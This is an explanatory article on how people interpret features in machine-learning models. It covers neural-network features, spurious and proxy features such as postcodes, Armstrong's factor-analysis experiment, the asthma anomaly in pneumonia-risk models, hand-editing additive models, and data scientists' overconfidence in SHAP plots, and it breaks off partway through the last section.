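# What a model's features mean: human judgement, spurious and socially loaded features, and the idea of a neutral model

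## What a feature is, and what it means to interpret one

In statistics and machine learning, a feature is a piece of information that a model uses to make a prediction. For example, a bank might predict whether an applicant will repay a loan using features such as income, existing debts and postcode. A computer can quickly calculate how much the postcode changes the prediction, but it is harder to work out what the postcode represents. It might carry information about the local job market or about the race of the people who live there, and finding out requires knowledge of the town and of how the bank keeps its records. People supply that knowledge, lately with some help from language models, and both can make mistakes.

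A fitted model is a formula whose adjustable numbers, its parameters, come from training on past data. The training procedure searches for the values that make the formula's outputs agree best with the recorded outcomes. With invented numbers, a very small fitted model for the bank could look like this:

log-odds of default = −2.0 + 0.4 × D + 0.7 × N

D is the applicant's debt as a multiple of yearly income. N is 1 for applicants who live in one particular postcode district and 0 for everyone else. The formula gives the natural logarithm of the odds of default, which are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Training determined the three numbers in the formula. D and N are input features, variables that somebody chose and gave to the model. In other models an input feature might be a patient's age, a blood test result or a word in a sentence.

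A learned feature is a pattern that a model forms internally during training, without anyone having defined it as an input. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron has a numerical value, its activation, that varies with the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that takes a large value at the word "blue" and stays near zero elsewhere. When researchers change this neuron's value, the output shifts towards or away from blue-related concepts. Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. Researchers therefore also look for learned features in directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. To find them, they often use sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active units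 from a large set.

Researchers use the word "feature" in several senses. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) distinguishes features in traditional machine learning, which correspond directly to attributes of the input data, from features in the study of networks' inner workings, which are abstractions that capture internal properties of the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that even people who study learned features apply the word variously to neurons, directions and components of larger circuits, and attributes this to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that "feature" can also mean either a component inside the model, such as a neuron, or the thing in the world that the component represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.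 Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the thing it represents the content.

### Three questions about one feature

Someone interpreting a feature may want to know what makes it active, what it does to the model's output, or what it stands for in the world. In the bank's model, N becomes active (takes the value 1) when an applicant's address falls in the district. It then adds 0.7 to the log-odds of default, which multiplies the odds by about 2, whatever the value of D. For an applicant who owes one year's income, the predicted probability of default rises from about 17% to about 29%. The formula does not show what living in the district has to do with repaying a loan.

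The text that activates a feature in a language model can differ in subject from the output the feature promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and that pushes the output towards the concept of war. A reader who knows both facts can see that the feature has to do with trade wars and bidding wars, but someone who looked only at the activating sentences would miss the connection to war. The researchers found that this is a general problem. Descriptions based on activating text were better at predicting which new sentences would activate a feature, while descriptions based on the words the feature promotes were better at predicting the effect of amplifying it. The gaps were often large, up to 15% to 30%, and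 descriptions that combined both sources generally did best on both tests.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures the distinction with two scores. Both start from a list of the twenty words or word pieces in the model's vocabulary that a feature's weights favour most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating words that appear on the list. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature on a neutral prompt and measure how much more probable the highest-ranked word on the list becomes, weighted by its rank. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two sizes of Gemma 2, a Google model. High input scores clustered in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, and few features had both.

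One feature in the sample had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Its top words were variants of "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Another feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it to a suitable level produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. "Hair" describes this feature's effect on the output fairly well, but not the words that activate it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar case, a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description of its inputs.

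To find out what activates a feature, researchers run the model over a body of text and record when the feature is active. They then change the feature's value and record how the output changes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that different datasets can lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same feature, but two teams using the same model, text and settings should get the same numbers.

No comparable procedure exists for determining what a feature stands for. Williams and colleagues ask what makes an internal component represent cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. It could be the component's relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other components, and philosophers have competing theories. One might reply that the relations to inputs and outputs, which can both be computed, are together enough. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites such a definition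 by Freiesleben, in which part of a model represents a human concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the concept's functional role in the prediction. Barez and colleagues likewise define a feature as a structure whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it.

These tests are sensible, but somebody must first propose the concept and decide which inputs count as instances of it. If every cat in the test photographs is indoors, the test cannot distinguish a cat feature from an indoor feature. A feature may also match a concept only partly. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only way the model represents refusal, and that some concepts inside a network may have no natural human description. A feature's role includes what it stands for as well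 as what it does to the output, so studying the model alone reveals only part of that role.

### What a postcode can stand for

Suppose the weight of 0.7 in the bank's model is accurate, meaning that applicants from the district defaulted more often in the records than others with the same debts. Several quite different things could explain that difference.

Household wealth may explain the link between district and repayment. Families with few savings can afford only certain districts, and they have less to draw on if they lose a wage. Wealth is then a confounder, a factor that influences both a feature and the outcome and so distorts the relation between them. In that case, moving a family to another district would not change its chance of repaying. If the bank added savings to the model as an input, the 0.7 might shrink towards zero.

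The postcode may also be a proxy, a feature that carries information about something else. In a city where Black and white residents live mostly in different districts, N predicts an applicant's race fairly well. Deleting the race column from the data does not remove that information, which can be present even if the bank never intended it.

The records may instead be at fault. The bank might have bought its data on this district from a smaller lender that marked every late payment as a default. N would then predict "default" very well in these data for a reason that has nothing to do with the residents. Most credit officers would call N a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the target in the data but that whoever is assessing it judges to be the wrong basis for the prediction. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for nonessential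 features of the input whose link with the label tends to change when the data change, as this link would once the bank kept its own records. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes four standards that researchers apply when they call a correlation spurious.

A socially loaded feature has a meaning or effect that depends on social categories such as race, gender, dialect or religion. The postcode is socially loaded if the district is home to a minority, because extra refusals there fall mainly on that group. Someone who doesn't know the city couldn't tell this from the code. The terms overlap, and a postcode that stands in for race is both a proxy and socially loaded. The column, the weight and the predictions could be identical in all of these cases.

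### Armstrong's metal blocks

People name features, and a name can sound right but be wrong. These errors are hard to catch because usually nobody knows the true answer. J. Scott Armstrong avoided this problem in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (1967) by making up data with a simple, fully known structure. The paper describes Tom Swift, a fictional researcher at a metals company who knows some factor analysis but no geometry, metallurgy or economics.

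Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many measured variables. Each measured variable has a loading on each factor, a number that shows how closely the two move together. The method doesn't name the factors, so the analyst looks at the variables with large loadings on a factor and thinks of a word that fits them.

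Swift's company has 63 solid rectangular blocks, seven from each of nine metals. Armstrong drew each block's thickness and width at random from the whole numbers 1 to 4 and its length from 1 to 6, with the width at least equal to the thickness and the length at least equal to the width. The properties of the metals came from a standard handbook. Swift's staff take eleven measurements: thickness, width, length, volume, density, weight, surface area, cross-sectional area, total edge length, internal diagonal and cost per pound. Six of these can be calculated from the other five, which are thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound.

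Swift used principal components, a closely related technique, and followed the conventions of the day. He kept only factors that accounted for more variance than a single measurement would, forced the factors to be uncorrelated, and counted a measurement as belonging to a factor if its loading was above 0.70 in absolute value. This produced three factors, which together accounted for 90.7% of the variance.

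| Swift's name | Measurements with large loadings (size only) | True dimensions involved |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Thickness 0.94, volume 0.93, surface area 0.86, width 0.74, weight 0.72, edge length 0.70 | Thickness and width, with length and density mixed in |
| Intensity | Density 0.96, cost per pound 0.92 | Density and cost, two separate properties |
| Shortness | Length 0.95, diagonal 0.88, cross-sectional area 0.74 | Mainly length, with width and thickness mixed in |

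The names make sense. The large loadings for compactness and shortness were all negative, so small blocks score high on compactness and short blocks score high on shortness, and "intensity" suits a metal that is heavy and expensive for its size. But Swift found three dimensions when there were five. He might also have concluded that surface area and volume measure the same thing, since their correlation was 0.969. A thin sheet of metal can have the same surface area as a cube and far less volume, but his basement happened to contain few blocks that would have shown this.

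In a different analysis with four factors, the results looked like thickness, width, length and intensity, which is much closer to the truth. But Armstrong remarks that this solution looks reasonable to readers because they already know the theory, and Swift had no reason to prefer it. When Swift added nine more physical properties, including hardness, melting point and reflectivity, he got five factors covering almost 90% of the variance. He struggled to name them, and settled on Impressiveness, Cohesiveness, Intensity, Transference and Length. The high percentage did not reveal the problem in either case. In a working-paper version from June 1967, Armstrong admitted that analysts, "myself included", had often tried one combination after another until the factors looked the way they wanted. The published article leaves this admission out.

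Many years later, Preacher and MacCallum (2003) replied to the experiment in detail in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*. They list six faults in Swift's method and argue that Armstrong had shown the effects of bad technique rather than a general failure of factor analysis. For instance, Swift forced his factors to be uncorrelated, although Armstrong's rules for generating the blocks made thickness, width and length rise together. The original data were unavailable, so Preacher and MacCallum reanalysed a reconstruction. With better criteria for the number of factors, and with correlated factors allowed, they obtained four: thickness, width, length, and a combined factor for density and cost. Density and cost stayed together partly because Swift had taken too few measurements related to either.

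So much of the failure came from the method, and "compactness" was a reasonable name for a badly extracted factor. The corrected method still required judgement. Preacher and MacCallum chose four factors over five partly because the fifth made the result no easier to interpret, and they recognised the four by looking at the measurements they knew to be basic. An analyst in Swift's position wouldn't know which measurements those were. Because Armstrong invented the episode and chose the factors' names himself, it shows that plausible names can go with a wrong account of the data, but not how often this happens in practice.

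The same worry has returned now that language models write the names. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a library of over 33,000 concepts labelled by a language model, and identifies one way such labels can fail. A group of text tags may occur together because of shared wording rather than shared meaning, and still receive a confident, fluent name. A second language model shown the same evidence may then approve the name, although no person would think of the concept independently or even recognise it. Checking one model's label with another therefore does not show whether the name means anything to people, so the researchers set out to compare the labels with ones that humans had written independently.

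### Interpretable features, and for whom

An input feature usually has a name from the start, because someone had to build the column. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that a named feature can still be hard to interpret. They claim that models are "only as interpretable as their features", so the people who have to use a regression may still not understand it even when they can see every weight.

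Their main case is a tool for child-welfare screeners, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The tool was a type of linear regression with more than 400 hand-made features, and it gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. In user studies, the screeners saw how much each feature had contributed to the score. Their confusion and distrust came mostly from the features themselves, rather than from the type of model or explanation. Some features were confusingly worded, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others had puzzling effects on the score. One expert noticed that two parents' missing dates of birth lowered the predicted risk significantly, "which I can't imagine is protective". The screener could see what made the feature active and how it changed the score, but the display didn't show what a missing date of birth meant in that county's files.

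Zytek and colleagues drew on this project and four others, in online education, cybersecurity, surgery and satellite monitoring, to draft a partial taxonomy of the properties a feature can have. Some of their examples come from an imaginary model that predicts a car's maximum speed.

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes that the users know | "Age", but not "x12" |
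| Human-worded | The phrasing most natural to the users | "The child has no siblings", not "the child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity that users can reason about | Horsepower, but not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to believe it relates to the target | Horsepower, for a car's maximum speed |
| Abstract concept | A combination of measures, usually one that experts define | "Participation" in an online course |
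| Trackable | A clear link back to the raw data | Mean heart rate, alongside the original trace |
| Simulatable | Enough information for users to recompute the value | Total miles travelled per year, from daily mileage |
| Predictive | Correlation with the target | Horsepower, or an obscure engineered variable such as "x12" |
| Model-compatible | A format that the model accepts without error | Numerical codes in place of categories |
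| Model-ready | The final form that training uses | Normalised horsepower |

A feature can have some of these properties and lack others. The engineered variable "x12" is predictive and model-ready, but nobody can read it. A car's colour is easy to read and understand but probably useless for predicting speed. Whether a feature is meaningful depends on what users believe, and they may be mistaken. Some predictive features look irrelevant to experts, and some features that look relevant have no predictive power.

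Different people need features to have different properties. The taxonomy distinguishes developers, who build models and mostly want performance; theorists, who study how models work; ethicists, who examine fairness and accountability; decision makers, such as the screeners; and the people whom the decisions affect. Developers can often work with features in their model-ready form, but decision makers usually cannot, and the form they want instead varies. Instructors on online courses found it useful to have many measurements combined into one concept, such as participation. Surgeons wanted the original signal rather than an average, and security analysts got more from the raw network logs than from the features computed from them. Satellite operators asked for a mark on any value that the software had filled in for a missing one.

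The evidence for all this comes from practical experience and, in some of the projects, user studies. It includes no controlled comparison of the same model with good and bad features. Little other evidence was available. Of the 106 papers on interpretable features that Zytek and colleagues reviewed, only 30 defined the term or offered a way to measure it, and only one had measured interpretability directly by studying users.

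They also describe what can go wrong when developers make features easier to understand. An explanation in everyday terms may be less faithful to what the model computes. Allowing only features that experts find meaningful would exclude unexpected patterns, some of which might turn out to be real and important. A reassuring name can also hide what goes into a feature. In their example, a model that predicts reoffending raises the risk score of Black defendants, and its developer folds race into a composite feature called "socioeconomic factors". Readers of the explanation would understand the phrase but couldn't tell from it how much of the effect was due to race.

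## Asthma in a model of pneumonia deaths

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to predict each new pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit people at high risk and doctors could safely treat the others at home. They had the records of 14,199 adults who had entered 78 American hospitals with pneumonia in the late 1980s, about 11% of whom had died. From more than 250 items in each record, clinical experts chose 46 features, including age, other illnesses, and the results of physical examinations, blood tests and chest X-rays.

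One of their methods was a rule learner, a program that searches records for rules of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this outcome". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts high risk when systolic blood pressure is below 60. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program also learned a much stranger rule from one of the project's datasets, that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than the general population.

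Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. But when the researchers asked about the rule, the project's doctors said it was probably true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. Asthmatics may also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. In these records, a history of asthma therefore indicated fast, aggressive treatment as well as an airway disease.

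The evidence for this account is mostly the doctors' judgement. Caruana and colleagues state it as fact, but in Caruana's later version, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), the doctors say only that asthmatics "probably" went to hospital or intensive care at once. The data could not confirm or refute the account, because none of the 46 features listed in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) records treatment.

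Studies of other diseases suggest that intensive care may not fully explain why pneumonia patients with asthma died less often. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers 2,469 people with severe sepsis, all in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, against 34.4% of those without asthma. Admission to intensive care can't explain this difference, since every patient was admitted, but these are raw death rates and the groups may have differed in age or earlier treatment. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, which pools Spanish studies of COVID-19, found that hospital patients with asthma had 27% lower odds of death than those without.

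### Why the neural networks stayed out of the trial

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. On one dataset the networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression, a weighted sum like the bank's formula, reached 0.77. On the 14,199 patients the gap was only about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues used a different measure and found even smaller differences. When eight models picked out the patients most likely to survive, their error rates were all within 1% of each other.

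The group still decided that the networks were too risky for a planned clinical trial. If the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks had surely picked it up too. The researchers knew several ways to correct that problem, but they worried more about similar ones that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive prompt and aggressive care, and a network might then treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. Anyone could read the rules and remove a dangerous one, which was not possible with the networks. The group therefore chose logistic regression. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but the researchers could see and change it.

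### How to read an additive model

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same patients with a type of model that is almost as easy to read as a logistic regression. A generalized additive model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The outcome y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death. The link function g converts this probability to log-odds. β₀ is a baseline shared by all patients, and x₁ to xₚ are the features. Each f is a shape function, a curve that shows how much a feature raises or lowers the log-odds at each of its values. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues also included ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. Their model had an AUC of 0.857 on the pneumonia data, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression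 and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes how training builds each curve from very small decision trees. Each tree uses a single feature and corrects a small part of the remaining error. The procedure cycles through all the features, often thousands of times, and then adds up each feature's trees. The resulting curve is a series of steps, which can jump or dip wherever that fits the training data better.

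The procedure also shifts every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. A feature raises the predicted risk where its curve is above zero and lowers it where the curve is below zero. In the pneumonia model, age 86 contributes about +0.35. For a patient with a baseline risk of 10%, or −2.2 in log-odds, this raises the prediction to about 13.6%. An age below 50 contributes −0.27, which lowers the same 10% baseline to about 7.8%. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which fits additive models to genetic sequences, recommends also checking how much data lies behind each change in a curve.

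The age curve is flat up to 50, rises slowly until about 66 and then climbs steeply. It has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement, which could change how active people are, their insurance and how soon they see a doctor. The jump at 86 may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an accident of the data. The drop after 100 is probably not real, since the dataset has very few patients of that age.

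Chest pain lowers the predicted risk, as asthma does. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since people with a history of chest pain may get care earlier and more aggressively. But the feature's name may be misleading. Caruana and colleagues call it "history of chest pain", whereas Cooper and colleagues, who worked with the original database, list pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. The two names suggest different explanations for the same curve. Someone with a long history of chest pain may already have a heart specialist, while someone whose chest began to hurt yesterday may have gone to hospital sooner.

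The heart-rate curve has a different problem. About 91% of the patients have a recorded heart rate of 0, because the company that compiled the database entered 0 when a value was either normal or missing from the medical record. Caruana and colleagues noticed that the curve barely changed between 40 and 120 beats per minute, then found that this was because no patient had a recorded value in that range.

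Blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can indicate kidney damage, follows the same convention. Most patients have a 0, which lowers their predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. That may be right, but the 0 also covers patients who tested normal. It could mean healthy kidneys or a doctor's favourable first impression, and this column alone doesn't show which.

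### One weight, two decisions

An invented example shows how treatment can reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose 25% of asthmatics with pneumonia die without intensive care and 6% die with it, and 95% of them receive it. Among other pneumonia patients, 11% die. The death rate among asthmatics in the records is then 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 25%, or about 7%. Because this is lower than 11%, a logistic regression fitted to these records with asthma as its only feature would give asthma a negative weight.

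| Invented group | Risk of death | Log-odds | Difference from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 11% | −2.09 | 0 |
| Asthmatics with their usual care | about 7% | −2.59 | about −0.5 |
| Asthmatics without intensive care | 25% | −1.10 | about +1.0 |

In this invented example, the fitted weight for asthma is about −0.5. It would be about +1.0 if no asthmatic received intensive care. The effect in the real data was smaller than the fitted one here. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) refitted an additive model to the pneumonia data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* and found that asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, a weight of about −0.2.

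Suppose an insurer expects 1,000 asthmatics with pneumonia next year and wants to forecast how many will die. With a weight of −0.5, the forecast is about 70 deaths, which is correct as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatics as before. "Correcting" the weight to +1.0 would raise the forecast to 250, which is far too many. But a doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic needs to know the risk without hospital care. In this example that risk is 25%, but the model gives 7%, which looks safer than average. If doctors sent all 1,000 home because of that prediction, and home care was no better than going without intensive care, about 250 would die instead of 70.

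Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal this danger. Those patients received the same care, so a weight of −0.5 predicts their deaths well. The prediction fails only once doctors act on it and the care changes. Ambrosino and colleagues recognised in 1995 that their data were limited in this way because they covered only hospital patients. Anyone using a model trained on such data to decide who can go home must assume that patients who did well in hospital would do equally well at home.

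Caruana concludes that whether a model is correct depends on what people will use it for. Asthma is a sound basis for the insurer's forecast but a spurious feature for the doctor's decision, even though the weight, patients and predictions are the same.

### The Table 2 fallacy

The doctor in this example would be mistaking a weight for a causal effect. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) describes a common version of this mistake. In many medical papers, the first table describes the participants and the second lists a coefficient for every variable in a regression. Readers naturally assume that each coefficient measures its variable's effect on the outcome.

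Their main example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke over ten years:

log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

They assume that age influences smoking, and that both influence the risks of HIV infection and stroke. Age and smoking then confound the relationship between HIV and stroke. Including them in the regression removes this confounding, so β₁ estimates the total effect of HIV. β₂ estimates only part of the effect of smoking. Because the regression compares people with the same HIV status, β₂ leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. β₃ likewise leaves out any effect that age has through smoking or HIV.

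Some coefficients can also be more trustworthy than others. Suppose an unrecorded factor influences both smoking and stroke. β₁ is still a valid estimate of the effect of HIV, but β₂ mixes the effect of smoking with that of the hidden factor. β₃ is distorted too, even if the hidden factor has nothing to do with age. Among people who smoke the same amount, those whose age made smoking unlikely probably had more of whatever else leads people to smoke, which creates a link between age and the hidden factor. Westreich and Greenland recommend either reporting only the coefficient that the study was designed to estimate, or fitting a separate regression for each effect. To estimate the total effect of smoking, for instance, they would leave HIV out of the regression.

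In the pneumonia model, the asthma term gives only part of asthma's effect on the predicted risk, because another of the 46 features counts how many of ten listed conditions a patient has, including asthma. For a patient with no other condition on the list, the asthma term lowers the predicted risk, but the increase in the count from zero to one raises it.

Even a valid causal estimate might not help the doctor. Asthma leads to intensive care, not the other way round, so the care is not a confounder here. If nothing else distorted the comparison in the invented example, −0.5 would correctly estimate the total effect of asthma, including the effect of the treatment that doctors give because of it. The doctor needs the effect of asthma without that treatment, which is a direct effect in Westreich and Greenland's terms.

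### Ways to repair the model

Caruana and colleagues propose either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it. Deleting it sets its curve to zero, so asthma no longer changes the prediction. This assumes that asthmatics have the same risk as similar patients without asthma. In the invented example, their predicted risk would rise from 7% to about 11%, still less than half the 25% they would face without intensive care. Redrawing the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk agrees better with medical knowledge. But few asthmatics in the records went without aggressive treatment, so a doctor has to use other evidence to decide how large the increase should be.

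Removing the asthma column before training is different, because the model could then learn part of the pattern through features that tend to accompany asthma, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, where it would be harder to spot. Caruana argues against this and recommends keeping such variables in a model that people can read and edit. The group in the 1990s could also have left asthmatics out of the training data, but the data would then have contained no evidence about such patients. Recording every asthmatic as a death was also possible, but it would have treated needing care as the same as dying.

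A pneumonia risk rule that American doctors use today does not include asthma in its score, so a doctor who considers asthma dangerous has to take it into account separately. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) presented the rule in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, where they sorted 14,199 hospital patients into five classes of risk. The rule counts cancer, liver disease, heart failure, cerebrovascular disease and kidney disease among coexisting illnesses, according to *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*. *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* reports that US guidelines recommend the rule for deciding whom to admit.

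Different data could address the cause of the problem. Ambrosino and colleagues planned to test their chosen model on records that included people treated at home. This helps only if those people resemble the patients doctors would send home in future. Doctors presumably kept the sicker asthmatics in hospital, so the asthmatics treated at home would make home treatment look safer than it is. Random assignment would remove that difference, but Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical.

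Hospitals can also record the treatments themselves. Lengerich and colleagues analysed intensive-care records from one hospital and found that the risk of death rose with blood sodium, as doctors would expect, but fell again above 150 milliequivalents per litre, a dangerously high level. The treatment records showed that doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients above that level. Smoothing out this dip because it looked wrong would have hidden a possible effect of treatment. Lengerich and colleagues see such dips as clues that patients with milder abnormalities might benefit from the same treatment, but they call for prospective studies to test this hypothesis.

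### Redrawing curves by hand

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models. Users select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it or delete its effect, and the program shows how the edit changes the model's accuracy and which patients it affects. Working with a physician, the researchers deleted the effect of asthma from the pneumonia model. They also smoothed the jump in risk at 86 and removed the drop after 100, because they feared very old patients might otherwise miss care they needed.

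The last of these edits affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program, a disproportionate number of them women, and lowered accuracy by 0.0004. When an edit affects so few patients, overall accuracy is of almost no use in judging whether it was right. For the asthma edit, accuracy could even be misleading, because the patients in the data received the usual care and the unedited model may well predict their deaths better.

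People who agree on why a curve has its shape may still disagree about whether to change it. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The predicted chance of repayment rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income. Five found this plausible, since people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five still removed the rise, and one explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." Another left it in, and another wanted to ask finance experts first. One of those who removed it also worried that an editing tool like this would let people add whatever relationship they liked.

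Researchers in other fields have since taken up model editing. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) applies it to models that find a type of storm cloud in satellite images, and stresses that experts can correct an additive model without retraining it. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) recommends first training for the best possible accuracy, then letting experts prune or extend the model, even if their changes make it less accurate.

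Hsiao and colleagues measured this loss in a model that predicts lateral spreading, in which wet ground slides sideways during an earthquake, at 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand. Shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, but the fitted curve lowered the risk where the water was less than 0.7 metres below the surface. Only 21 training sites had water that shallow, and the ground had spread at only two of them. The researchers replaced this curve and the one for the strength of shaking with smooth curves that run in the physically expected direction. They also redrew the curve for distance to the river as a single step and adjusted the terms that combine these features.

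On test sites, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80, while false alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of the sites. One of the new errors was a site 90 metres from the river that had shaken hard but not spread. The original model had classified it correctly, using a term that treated strong shaking near a river as a sign of safety. Hsiao and colleagues defend the edited model because its terms agree with physics, and suggest that soil type, missing from the data, may have kept the ground in place.

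If they are right, the odd curves were partly making up for the missing soil data, and the edit removed information that was useful in Christchurch. The same curves could be badly wrong in a city with different soil. All of the test sites were in Christchurch, so the results show how much worse the edit made predictions there, but not whether it would improve them elsewhere.

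## Data scientists and clinicians as readers of features

The doctors on the pneumonia project could explain why asthma seemed protective because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. People who build models often know the software much better than they know the hospital. One study tested how well data scientists could spot problems from plots of a model's features, and another compared clinicians' judgement with the patterns a model had found in hospital records.

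In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists who used either an additive model, which shows its shape functions directly, or SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the input features. People often use SHAP on models too complex to read.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. In SHAP the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction.

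Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses age and education to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Its average prediction is 24%, and its prediction for one particular woman is 60%. Fixing only her age and averaging over education levels gives 32%. Fixing only her education and averaging over ages gives 40%. If age is added first, it contributes 8 points and education contributes 28, but if education is added first, it contributes 16 and age contributes 20. SHAP averages the two orders, giving 14 points to age and 22 to education, which add up to the 36 points between 24% and 60%.

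With n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the average prediction when the calculation fixes only the features in S. The factorial factor is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

If an error in the data makes the model favour people of a certain age, SHAP will correctly show a high score for that age, and the reader has to notice that something is wrong.

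### Six problems in a census dataset

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often faced at work. They then built these problems into a task for eleven participants. Each participant received a dataset, a fitted model, a set of plots and a printed tutorial. Six used an additive model, and five used SHAP on a tree-based model of similar accuracy. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000.

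| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age changed to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" listed as different types of work | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two features for the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours divided into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
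| Changes over time | A question about whether the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases for debugging | A request to improve the model using 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

The scoring was lenient. Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for saying they would want more tests. The questions also directed them to the relevant features. Most realised that 1994 data might be out of date and that 20 errors were too few to learn much from. But they had to find the other four problems in the features, and they did so only 11 times out of a possible 44. They still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

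The false ages produced a sharp spike at 38 in the predictions. One participant remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran statistical tests on the data and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" But the test used the same altered records as the model, so it could not have revealed the error. Some participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular, and one guessed that SHAP "must be doing something right".

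### Reasonable stories about shuffled plots

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real plots, and the others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

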